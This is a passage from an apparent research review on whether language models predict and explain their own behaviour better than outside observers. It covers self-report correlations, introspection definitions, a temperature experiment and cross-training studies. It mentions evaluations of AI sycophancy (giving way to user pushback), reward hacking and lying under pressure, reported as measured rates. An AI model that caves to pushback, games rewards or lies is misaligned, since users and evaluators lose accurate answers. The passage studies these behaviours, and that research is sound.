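Blandfort and Pawar gave each model its own measured rates for some conditions of an evaluation and asked it to predict its rates for others. In the pushback test, for example, a model might be told how often it had given in on several exam subjects and then estimate its rate for law. The average correlation with behaviour was +0.19, up from +0.04 when models based their self-reports on a description. They then gave the same records to a fixed outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, and told it which model it was profiling. The analyst's correlation was +0.28. The average difference between the model and the analyst was −0.10, with an interval from −0.19 to −0.02.

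| Evaluation | The model reads its own record | The analyst reads the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Sycophancy | +0.38 | +0.37 |
| Reward hacking | +0.44 | +0.48 |
| DiscrimEval | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| PropensityBench | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| τ² policy | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| τ² transfer | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| MASK | +0.21 | +0.66 |

Much of the analyst's lead comes from MASK, the test of lying under pressure. In a simple average over the other seven evaluations, the analyst is only about 0.05 ahead. On the tuning split, the models did better than the analyst, scoring +0.27 from their own records over seven evaluations, compared with +0.23. These results are good evidence that models have no large advantage in reading their own records, but much weaker evidence that an outsider reads them better.

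The target was ahead of the analyst on τ² policy, where models have the least behaviour in common, as it was on the tuning split (+0.29 against +0.04). But with only seven test conditions, a gap of this size could easily be chance, and the analyst may be bad at forecasting long airline conversations.

### Separating the record from the reader

A comparison with a single analyst is inconclusive, because the analyst may be better or worse at reading records than the models it is compared with. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of six models read the records of all six, including its own, and predict conditions that the records left out. This produced 36 pairs of reader and subject on each of five evaluations.

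Each reader's score is its accuracy on its own record minus its average accuracy on the other five. General skill raises a reader's accuracy on every record, so the subtraction removes its effect. Averaging the scores over all six models cancels out differences in how predictable they are, as in identity transfer.

Readers scored +0.24 on their own records and +0.25 on those of other models. The average advantage from reading their own records was 0.00, ranging from −0.06 to +0.02 on individual evaluations. These figures come from the tuning split and the six smaller models, so they are not comparable with the +0.19 and +0.28 above, but comparisons within the grid are fair.

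Whether a model knew whose record it was reading also made almost no difference. In the grid, each record came with the subject's name and a statement that it belonged to another AI model. Models did about as well on their own records with this label as without it (a difference of −0.01).

The readers could still have started with different amounts of knowledge, so the researchers also measured how much each gained from the record over answering without one. The models gained 0.13 from their own records, other models in the group gained 0.24 from the same kind of material, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.08. Claude Sonnet 4's small gain suggests that much of its accuracy came from prior knowledge about AI assistants. The grid removes this kind of difference between readers.

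A calibration step that uses the record makes the tie look slightly closer than it is. When a model gives nearly the same number for every condition, this step produces most of the variation in its final predictions, so they will agree no matter who reads the record. But any sizeable advantage obscured in the grid would have to show up in the remaining cases, and none of the five evaluations found one there.

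Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the useful information is in the record, not in any special relationship between the record and its subject. A developer could use this by letting a system look up its own past behaviour. The system could then describe itself more accurately without privileged access, and another model with the same records could check the description.

### What counts as introspection

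Some definitions of introspection allow a model's self-reports to be no more accurate than an outside observer's. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. Their "lightweight" definition doesn't require privileged access. It follows accounts of human introspection in which people work out their own mental states in much the same way as they work out other people's.

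In one of the two cases Comșa and Shanahan consider, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which included reading the poem aloud several times. The model could not have done that, and they think the description most likely imitates what human writers say.

The other case concerns temperature, a number that a developer sets to control how randomly a model picks its words. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the likeliest next word, and at a high one it picks unlikely words more often. The model isn't told the setting, but it can read its own text, which the setting affects. At a low setting, Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote that its responses had been consistent and correctly estimated that its temperature was "relatively low". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal example of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and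 the text led to the report.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the grammar study described earlier, argues that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person then says they have a fever, the report is accurate and was caused by their internal state, but hardly anyone would call it introspection. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. They argue that introspection would be valuable because it could replace outside evaluators, and a report doesn't provide that benefit if an outsider could have produced it with no more computation.

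The comparison must limit the outsider's resources, because otherwise the outsider could copy an open model, measure everything inside it and match almost any report. With the limit, a model would qualify if it could easily state something that an outsider could find only with a resource-intensive probe.

Applying the same rule to behaviour makes some predictions much less interesting than others. Asking a model which word it would write next takes about as much compute as letting it write the word, so an outsider can get the answer directly. But asking how often it would break an airline's rules in 100 long conversations takes far less compute than running the conversations, so an accurate self-report of that rate could beat anything an outsider could do with the same compute.

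### The temperature experiment

To test the example, Song and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft) and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some just for a sentence. The researchers ran every prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures between 0 and 2.

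All four models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Three of them also answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models seem to have based their answers on how imaginative the sentence was, which depended mostly on the prompt.

A second study added outside observers. It used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. The four models read each sentence, along with a description of the prompt, and judged the temperature at which it was written. The reader was sometimes the model that had written the sentence and sometimes another model. If writing the sentence had given a model extra information about its temperature, its judgment right after writing should have been the most accurate. That judgment was no more accurate than a different model's, and none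 of the judgments beat chance.

Later work treats this as evidence against privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists it among the negative results, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) concludes that the models relied on surface cues that anyone could use. However, both sides scored at chance, so the tie shows only that neither could do the task. Reports at chance accuracy would also fail the lightweight definition, which requires accuracy.

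Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask about because it is applied after the network has scored the possible next words, so the network has no direct access to it. A model could fail this test and still have access to its confidence or its plans, which arise inside the network. The experiment shows that a plausible report about an internal setting can come entirely from the text, but it is weak evidence about introspection in general.

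### Objections that accuracy cannot answer

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that the temperature reports would not be introspective even if they were accurate, because they rest on public text. She compares the model to a person who writes a paragraph about elephants, rereads it and concludes from the muddled sentences that they must have been anxious. A stranger could make the same inference. Philosophers often hold that people can't be wrong about whose state they are introspecting. I may be wrong about whether I am hungry, but I can't notice hunger by introspection and wonder whether it belongs to someone else. A model that judges temperature from a paragraph, however, can be wrong about who wrote the paragraph.

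Philosophers dispute whether human introspection always has this immunity, so the argument will not persuade someone who accepts the lightweight definition. The answerer signature described in the last section is close to the mistake Zakharova has in mind, although the information in that case was private.

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, from May 2026, holds that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not enough. Strong introspection would also need a second-order process, which is a computation about another of the model's own computations (the first-order process). Either can fail without the other, and a first-order failure makes the answer wrong, while a second-order failure may leave the answer right but the level of confidence wrong. The paper argues that behaviour alone can't show that a model has a second-order process, and that researchers would also need evidence from inside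 the model, such as a separate circuit that does the monitoring.

On this view, beating an observer is only a minimum requirement, and some well-known results don't meet it. In one type of experiment, researchers label sentences according to a model's internal activity while it reads them, then show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. Other researchers had taken success at this task as a sign that models monitor themselves. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that simple classifiers did equally well using only the input text. When the researchers changed the labels so that the meaning of the sentences no longer revealed them, the models' accuracy fell close to chance.

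For privileged access, the paper requires that the label depend on internal states in a way that "the input alone" does not reveal. No unaltered model can meet this requirement literally, because the input and the model's fixed settings together determine its internal activity. An observer with a copy of the model and enough computing power could always recalculate the label. The requirement makes sense only for an observer with limited resources, so it needs something like the limit on computation that Song and colleagues propose.

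### Explanations by the model and by others

Two papers from early 2026 report that models do have an advantage over outsiders. The larger, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tests explanations instead of forecasts. A model reads a short description, for example of a patient, answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two details. If the explanation reflects how the first model decides, it should help the predictor guess correctly.

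The paper measures the help as the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors from 72.5% to 82.1%, cutting their average error by about 35%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped the predictors on average.

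Any sensible explanation might do this, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. They also excluded predictors related to whichever model had written the explanation.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference in points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
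| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The advantage appears in all five families and is clearly larger than sampling error, but it is small. Without an explanation, predictors were wrong in a little under 30% of cases, so these differences amount to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Another model's explanation would have provided about nine tenths of the benefit. On moral dilemmas, which are closest to the behaviour that safety evaluators study, the difference in gain was only 0.9 points, compared with 4.6 on breast cancer recurrence.

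Hidden reasoning could account for some of this advantage. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model explaining itself can draw on that text, which an outsider never sees. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason this way, still showed an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also showed one with reasoning switched off, of 3.4 and 8.9 points, in a separate comparison where each received the other's explanations. With reasoning on, the advantage was smaller for GPT-5.2 but larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (4.9 to 6.5 points), so reasoning could explain part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage.

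Even with reasoning switched off, an explanation given before the answer could influence that answer, much as written reasoning does. The researchers randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, so comparing the two orders would show whether the advantage depends on the explanation coming first.

A bigger problem is that the outside explainers weren't observing the target. Each explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's. It had no record of the target's other decisions and wasn't told that its explanation would be used to predict a different model. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short tenure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and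 longer tenure. All five predictors were right when given the target's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

So the experiment is closer to identity transfer than to a comparison with an equally informed outsider. It gives good evidence that explanations contain something specific to the model, which pure recitation would not produce. It doesn't show that an outsider who had seen 50 of the target's earlier decisions would explain the next one worse. Similarity between explainer and target could also contribute, since a model from another family probably weighs the details of a case differently. All the explainers came from other families, so the results can't show whether a close relative's explanations would have worked as well.

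### Models that predict themselves and their peers

The other positive result is Naphade and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that models predict themselves better than peer models predict them. Their 796-item benchmark includes predicting words and decisions, as well as two tasks that work backward from a model's output. In one, a model sees a response and has to pick which of several similar prompts produced it. In the other, a model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model tries to guess the word.

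Naphade and colleagues scored each model's predictions about itself and about the others. They also calculated a version of the grid that removes differences in observer skill and target difficulty by subtracting the score expected from the observer's and target's separate averages. If an observer averages 60 over all targets, a target averages 50 over all observers, and the whole grid averages 55, the expected score for that pair is 60 + 50 − 55 = 55. An actual score of 63 would then be an advantage of 8 specific to the pair. They use logarithms of the scores for this calculation. Subtracting the expected score is the right control for differences in skill between observers, but they show the results only as heat maps, with no average advantage or interval.

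A summary table in the paper suggests that the advantage is uneven. It lists scores for ten models and a separate row called "Self Introspection". The paper does not define that row, but it appears to be the average score of models predicting themselves, while the other rows average each model's scores over all targets. On that reading, the comparison looks like this:

| Task | Models on themselves | Average of the ten models' rows |
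|---|---|---|
| Predicting a word of the response | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| Predicting a decision after reasoning | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Picking the prompt behind a response | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| Guessing a word from clues | 94.4% | 95.3% |

Models would then have an advantage over outside observers when they predict their own output from a prompt, but not when they work backwards from a finished response. That would fit the procedural explanation from the last section.

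Hidden reasoning is harder to exclude here than in the study of explanations. The researchers told the models not to think step by step, but some, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, can reason internally before they reply. The paper does not report whether the researchers switched this off. A model that silently drafted its response could find the second word by reading its draft, while another model could consult only a draft of its own.

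The advantage could also come from similarity. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any peer, so it may predict itself best simply because its own guess about a response is the closest match. Naphade and colleagues did not adjust for this, but their set includes related models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o mini predicted GPT-4o better than equally skilled unrelated models did, this would suggest that similarity accounts for part of the advantage.

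The positive and negative results can be reconciled because they involve different kinds of questions. Models have shown an advantage over outside observers when asked about their response to a particular case they are handling, or to a close variant of it. The ties in Blandfort and Pawar's records concern rates across many cases, which no single response contains. A model could have some private information about what it is about to do without having any about how it usually behaves.

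### Human observers and sealed predictions

All the observers in these experiments are language models or simpler classifiers. No published study seems to have compared people's predictions of a model with the model's own predictions from the same evidence, although Nisbett and Wilson used this design to study people. Results for model observers may not carry over to human ones, because the value of a self-explanation depends a good deal on who reads it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker predictors by 11 or 12 points and that of the two stronger ones by about 5.

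A study with human observers would need to control for their experience with language models. Someone who has used a model every day for months knows things about it that aren't in the experimenter's records, while a newcomer may not know that assistants tend to give way to a confident user. Paying the observers for accuracy, as Morris and colleagues did, would also make sense.

A protocol proposed in August 2026, which nobody had run at the time, would compare a system with outside observers over a longer period. The system must keep its memory between sessions, and its model version must stay fixed throughout. The system predicts what it will do in future situations, such as whether it will hold a position or revise it when a user objects. The experimenters seal the predictions so that the system can't read them later and act to make them come true. Observers forecast the same choices from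 transcripts of the system's past sessions. The experimenters then create the situations in later sessions and score both sets of predictions.

Predicting future sessions helps because the system can't copy the answer from text it has already written. The proposal also gives observers more history than the system has. That would make a win for the system more convincing but a loss harder to interpret, since better-informed observers can hide a real advantage just as more skilled ones can. The observers would also need the system's stored notes, or it could win by remembering something they never saw. If the protocol were run on several such systems, and each also predicted the others from their notes and transcripts, the results would separate a system's knowledge of itself from its skill at reading a record.

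## Training a second model to predict the first

A second model that sees the first model's behaviour only in a prompt can use only the examples that fit there, whereas fine-tuning can supply tens of thousands. Researchers can therefore fine-tune the first model and a second, "cross-trained" model on the same records of the first model's behaviour, then compare how well each predicts that behaviour in new cases. If the first model still predicts itself better, the second model's lower accuracy is less likely to be due to a lack of evidence.

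Binder and colleagues turned this idea into what is now the standard test. They define a model as introspecting on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a second, stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. In practice, they give the second model records of the first model's behaviour instead of its full training data, and assume that the records are about as useful for this purpose.

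### How the training works

With Llama 70B as the target and GPT-4o as the outsider, the test has five steps:

1. The researchers give Llama short tasks, such as continuing a list of animals, and record its answers.
2. They turn each answer into a question about one of its properties. For example, they ask Llama to suppose that it had been given the list, and to name the second character of its response.
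3. They fine-tune Llama on 30,000 such questions, with the recorded properties as the correct answers.
4. This training slightly changes Llama's behaviour, so they record the trained Llama's answers and fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about those.
5. They ask both models about tasks that neither saw in training, and score the predictions against what the trained Llama does.

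The fourth step slightly favours GPT-4o because it learns from the behaviour that the test will measure, while Llama learned from records of GPT-4o's earlier behaviour.

The questions ask about a property of the response, such as its second character, because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the hypothetical and simply respond. The models also had to answer without written reasoning, since they could otherwise have written out the response and read the character from it.

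The training questions came from six collections of tasks and the test questions from six others, but both sets covered the same properties. For example, a model might be trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be tested on the second character of its animal lists. The test therefore measures transfer to new tasks but not to new kinds of question.

The table shows how often each trained model predicted each target correctly.

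| Target | Predictions by Llama 70B | Predictions by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | **48.5%** | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | **49.4%** |

The models averaged 49% accuracy when predicting themselves and 34% when predicting each other, an advantage of about 15 percentage points. Testing in both directions matters because GPT-4o is more capable than Llama. That could explain why GPT-4o predicted its own behavior better than Llama predicted GPT-4o's, but not why Llama was better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama. GPT-4 also predicted its own behavior better than other models could. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points, which Binder and colleagues attribute to its weaker general abilities.

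Before training, the models did about as well as a fixed guess (32.6% correct for GPT-4o), so their advantage is unlikely to come from facts about themselves that they had already memorised. A developer who asks these questions of a model without this training will also see little of the advantage.

### Whether the outsider had a fair chance

A cross-trained model could predict the target less accurately than the target predicts itself simply because it hasn't learned enough about the target. Blandfort and Pawar consider the average behaviour of other models a stronger control than an imitator trained on a finite set of examples.

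Binder and colleagues tested whether more data would help by varying how many examples of Llama's behaviour GPT-4o received. GPT-4o's accuracy barely improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%, slightly above its score in the main comparison but 13 percentage points below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself. More examples of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

However, the plateau shows only how much one training method could extract from the records, which may contain more information. The second character of a completion depends on the exact word Llama would choose. Llama can find that word by processing the task as usual, whereas GPT-4o would have to learn Llama's word choices across every topic in the test. Fine-tuning may teach GPT-4o the format and a few broad habits long before it teaches those word choices. The result is therefore good evidence that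 Llama could find the answer much more easily, but weaker evidence that no other model could learn to predict it.

The wording of the training questions may also have lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, because they addressed it as "you" even though the correct answers described Llama. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome this, and their early experiments supported them.

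In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain what had influenced an answer. Even when the training explanations described a similar model from another family, the trained model's explanations often fitted its own behaviour better than the other model's. A GPT-4o trained on Llama's records might likewise keep predicting what GPT-4o would say instead of what Llama would say. The effect seems to require training examples that agree fairly well with the model's own behaviour. It may therefore have been weak in Binder and colleagues' tests, which used tasks that different models answer differently.

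A researcher can easily check whether the training has produced a competent observer of the target by scoring the cross-trained model's predictions against both its own behaviour and the target's, as with the answerer signature. If the predictions fit the model's own behaviour better, it has not. Asking about "the assistant" or a named model would also remove the misleading "you".

### The rephrasing objection

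Some critics doubt that the questions require a model to consider itself. Suppose the prompt asks what the second character of the model's response would be if it had to continue the list "lion, tiger, wolf". After training on 30,000 examples, the model may have learned to ignore the hypothetical and give the second letter of the next animal in the list. If Llama would continue with "bear" and GPT-4o with "fox", each will predict itself better than the other model predicts it, without needing any notion of itself.

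One reply is that untrained models predicted themselves poorly, so they do not treat the hypothetical as a mere rephrasing by default, though training could have taught them to. A better reply is that even the simpler question requires the model to work out its response and then extract a property from it, without writing either step down. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed this way, which they call self-simulation. For some properties, such as whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options, the result is informative about the model.

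The two sides therefore describe much the same process and disagree mainly about whether to call it introspection. As with the answerer signature, the knowledge is private but procedural, and it need not include a general description of the model.

Two further experiments by Binder and colleagues help rule out memorised facts as an explanation, but they leave this dispute open. One tested whether predictions reflected how often a model gives each answer. If a model continues a list with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, its prediction for the second character should be "a" 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, not these percentages. On the animal lists, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error in its predicted percentages from 23.0 to 8.7, while the cross-trained model's error was 21.3. Llama improved less on other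 properties.

In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself again, this time on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it responded to other prompts too. The new training included no hypothetical questions, yet on prompts where the behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

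A model that relied on remembered facts about its old behaviour should have favoured that behaviour. It would pass both tests if it simply worked out the next animal and took its second letter, because any change in its choice of animals would carry over to the letters.

### Where the advantage disappeared

Self-simulation would explain the failures on longer responses mentioned earlier, such as film reviews. A model can perhaps settle on a single word before it replies, but not a whole review. A person who dislikes violent films knows that their review of one would be negative without having to compose it. If the models had this kind of general knowledge about their tendencies, they could have predicted the sentiment without simulating the text, so their failure suggests that they lacked this knowledge or couldn't use it.

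The result on sycophancy is more informative because both models clearly learned the task. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would influence a model's answers. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a fixed guess. GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, did at least as well, scoring 76.5%. Predicting sycophancy is also much closer to the pushback test, and to what developers want to know, than predicting the second character of an animal's name.

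The training also did not produce broader self-knowledge. On a separate set of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, the trained models improved consistently only on a task about predicting their own output, which resembled the training. They showed no clear gain in coordinating their answers with copies of themselves.

### An earlier test with two similar models

The idea of cross-training predates *Looking Inward*. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate, before answering a trivia question, whether they would get it right. Such estimates could reflect only how hard the question is in general. To test this, the researchers used two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text.

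Each model was first trained on its own record of right and wrong answers to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly. Model A gave itself an average chance of 46% on the questions that only A got right, and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B gave itself 48% on the questions that only B got right, and 41% on those that only A got right. The estimates therefore contained a little information about the particular model as well as about the difficulty of the questions.

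They then trained each model on both records. The AUROC scores below measure how well the estimates separated the questions the target could answer from those it couldn't.

| Model trained to predict | Target: model A | Target: model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | **0.863** | 0.846 |
| Model B | 0.863 | **0.872** |

Model B predicted itself better than model A predicted B, but the two models predicted A equally well. Averaged over both targets, the advantage of self-prediction is only 0.013. B's better result may only mean that it learned the task somewhat better. Kadavath and colleagues call the results "mixed but encouraging".

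The advantage is small partly because the two models have the same size and architecture. This matches their abilities, but it also means they know many of the same facts, so the second can successfully predict the first by judging how hard a question is. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the comparison on only the questions where the models differed, so shared answers do not seem to be the full explanation.

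### Conflicting results on changes to the prompt

More recent studies examine whether an answer would change if part of the prompt were different. Their results conflict, even between studies that use almost the same pair of models.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B". They trained predictors to say whether a target model's answer would change without the hint, and what that answer would be. A prediction counted as correct only if both parts were right. Qwen3-8B correctly predicted 83.4% of its own answers, while a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the same records predicted 58.1% of them. When Llama was the target, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%.

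The self-advantage averages 16 points, close to that in *Looking Inward*. The advantages of 25 and 7 points are not directly comparable, because the researchers used a different hint for each target so that both would change their answers often enough. They also avoided the problem with "you" by asking how "the assistant answer" would change.

Li and colleagues also found that the target had an advantage on questions about its own internal activity, but those comparisons are less fair. In one, the predictor received a pattern from inside the target and had to describe what kind of text activates it. A model of a different size has to learn to translate such patterns into its own internal format. When the researchers trained this translation step in advance for Llama 3.1 70B, its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1, against 76.2 for the target, so most of the larger model's deficit came from the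 difference in format. A close relative of the target did as well as the target. The next section discusses similarity between models.

*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, applies the same test to a much wider range of behaviour. Its researchers searched responses to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, then used an AI agent to edit the prompts and see which edits changed it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

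The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 questions about themselves and, separately, on the same number about each other. They tested the predictors on about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions per target. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

The paper offers two explanations for the conflict with Li and colleagues. Privileged access may be fragile, as Binder and colleagues' failure to find it with hints suggests. Or it may take more data to appear when the behaviour is more varied, because both models first have to learn what the target generally does.

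It could also be because the predictors saw different evidence. Li and colleagues' predictors saw the exam question and the hint, but not the target's original answer. To give an exact match, a predictor had to know which letter the target would choose without the hint, and the target could find out by answering the question. In the August study, both predictors read the target's full response before judging the edit, so the outsider started with much more information than in Li and colleagues' study. All four trained predictors also came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same material without training on the target. This suggests they relied mainly on clues a capable reader could find in the text. Adding the target's original answer to Li and colleagues' prompts would show whether the outsider catches up.

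*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also trained Llama and Qwen models on each other's behaviour and found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. Success depended at least as much on the predictor's general capability. Together, these results suggest that a model is most likely to predict itself better than an outsider when it can work out a short answer of its own that the outsider has not seen. They provide little evidence that models have a wider ability to know what influences their behaviour.

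### Training changes the behaviour being predicted

Fine-tuning changes a model, so a model that scores well against records of its earlier behaviour may have learned only to describe how it behaved before fine-tuning. Researchers need to run the fine-tuned model again and score its predictions against its new behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models to predict how often it would answer "yes" to groups of questions about its behaviour and views. From these predictions they calculated each model's acquiescence gap, which is how much more often it affirms something when that requires saying "yes" than when it requires saying "no". If a model affirms a behaviour 70% of the time when "yes" affirms it, but only 50% when "no" does, the gap is 20 percentage points. They chose this measure because models have different gaps despite similar overall rates of agreement.

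| Model | Before training: correlation with own behaviour | After training: correlation with new behaviour | After training: correlation with old behaviour | Change in the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 |

All four models improved on groups of questions held out from training. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly describes its old behaviour. In their table, however, Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better, and only Qwen's clearly fit the old behaviour better. Scoring against the old records would therefore have overstated Qwen's accuracy and understated Llama's.

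Guo and colleagues focused on the difference between a model's behaviour before and after training. They used explanations of Qwen3-8B's original behaviour to train it to explain how its answer would change if a hint or other cue were removed. A penalty during training reduced changes in the model's behaviour but did not eliminate them, so in some cases an accurate explanation of the old model would be wrong about the new one. In those cases, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.

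Without the penalty, the behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the old model better. The researchers also checked that the new behaviour had not become easier for any outsider to explain. Their results are good evidence that the model was doing more than repeating its training examples.

To look for a mechanism, they also transferred internal activity from one exam question to another. The effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanation seems to reuse much of the computation that produces the answer, as self-simulation would predict.

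A penalty of this kind can also protect a finished model from unwanted changes. In the August study, Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour stayed almost the same when such a penalty was used. Its predictions did not improve, but a developer could use this method to add self-prediction training without repeating the rest of the model's training or continuing to collect new records.

### Subtracting a gain in predictability

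Training can also make a model easier for any observer to predict. If its behaviour becomes more typical of AI assistants, a self-report based on recitation will become more accurate even though the model has learned nothing about itself. Measuring its behaviour again after training does not solve this problem, because the new behaviour may be more typical.

Blandfort and Pawar therefore compare two changes. One is the change in the correlation between self-reports and behaviour. The other is the change in the correlation between the cross-model behaviour mean and the same behaviour. A rise in the cross-model correlation indicates that the trained model has become more like the others. They subtract the second change from the first:

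$$\text{self-specific gain}=\Delta r_{\text{self-report}}-\Delta r_{\text{cross-model mean}}$$

On DiscrimEval, the test of bias in decisions about applicants, training Llama to predict its rates raised the self-report correlation by 0.22. The cross-model mean improved by 0.13, so a little over half of the apparent gain could come from more typical behaviour, leaving 0.09. For Gemma, the gains were 0.41 and 0.12, leaving 0.29. When the researchers instead trained Llama on questions like Binder and colleagues', subtracting the cross-model gain left almost nothing.

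These remainders need some caution. Blandfort and Pawar's reliability filter excluded Llama and Qwen from another analysis of the same DiscrimEval results because their behaviour was too noisy to score. Gemma and DeepSeek passed, but DeepSeek's self-reports improved by only 0.04. Its remainder is 0.14 because the cross-model mean became 0.10 worse at predicting DeepSeek's behaviour, and subtracting that negative change increases the remainder. Only Gemma's result is substantial evidence that the training taught a model something specific about itself, and Gemma showed no similar gain in its self-reports on exam accuracy or sycophancy.

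Subtracting the cross-model mean also corrects only for a model becoming more typical. A model that began to answer "yes" to everything would be easier to predict without becoming more typical. Binder and colleagues handled this by resampling their prompts so that responses were about equally varied before and after training, and their results held. Their cross-trained models offer further protection, because they learned from the target's behaviour after its training and could use any new regularity in it. For a new test, retraining the second model on the target's changed behaviour is the more thorough control, but subtracting the cross-model mean takes less work if the other models' rates are already available.

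### Single answers and general tendencies

Even a real gain in predicting single answers may not help a model answer the questions developers ask. Following Binder and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on 30,000 questions about properties of the model's own next response. They then tested the models on new questions of that kind and on ordinary self-reports about rates.

| Model | Correct about single answers, before → after | Self-report correlation, before → after |
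|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

A fixed guess would have scored between 38% and 43% on the single answers, so all four models learned the task well. Their accuracy alone doesn't show whether they used privileged access, since a different model trained on the same 30,000 examples might also have improved. But it does make weak training an unlikely reason that the self-reports barely changed. Showing the models the exact test items did not reveal a benefit either. Llama's correlation on those predictions rose from +0.45 to +0.50, while DeepSeek's fell from +0.40 to +0.33.

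Blandfort and Pawar propose that training a model to predict its own behavior improves only the kind of prediction it practices. Training on single answers improves predictions of single answers, and training on rates improves some reports of rates. They suggest that the model's internal activity already contains its next answer as it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the prediction. But its response to any one conversation doesn't represent how often it gives in to pushback across hundreds of them, so training on rates can only teach it to associate a familiar group of situations with a number.

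Their results fit this account only loosely. After Gemma was trained on rates, its predictions from the exact test items improved from +0.12 to +0.72 on PropensityBench, although the training had never asked about individual PropensityBench items. The other models showed no such improvement. Blandfort and Pawar present the account as a hypothesis.

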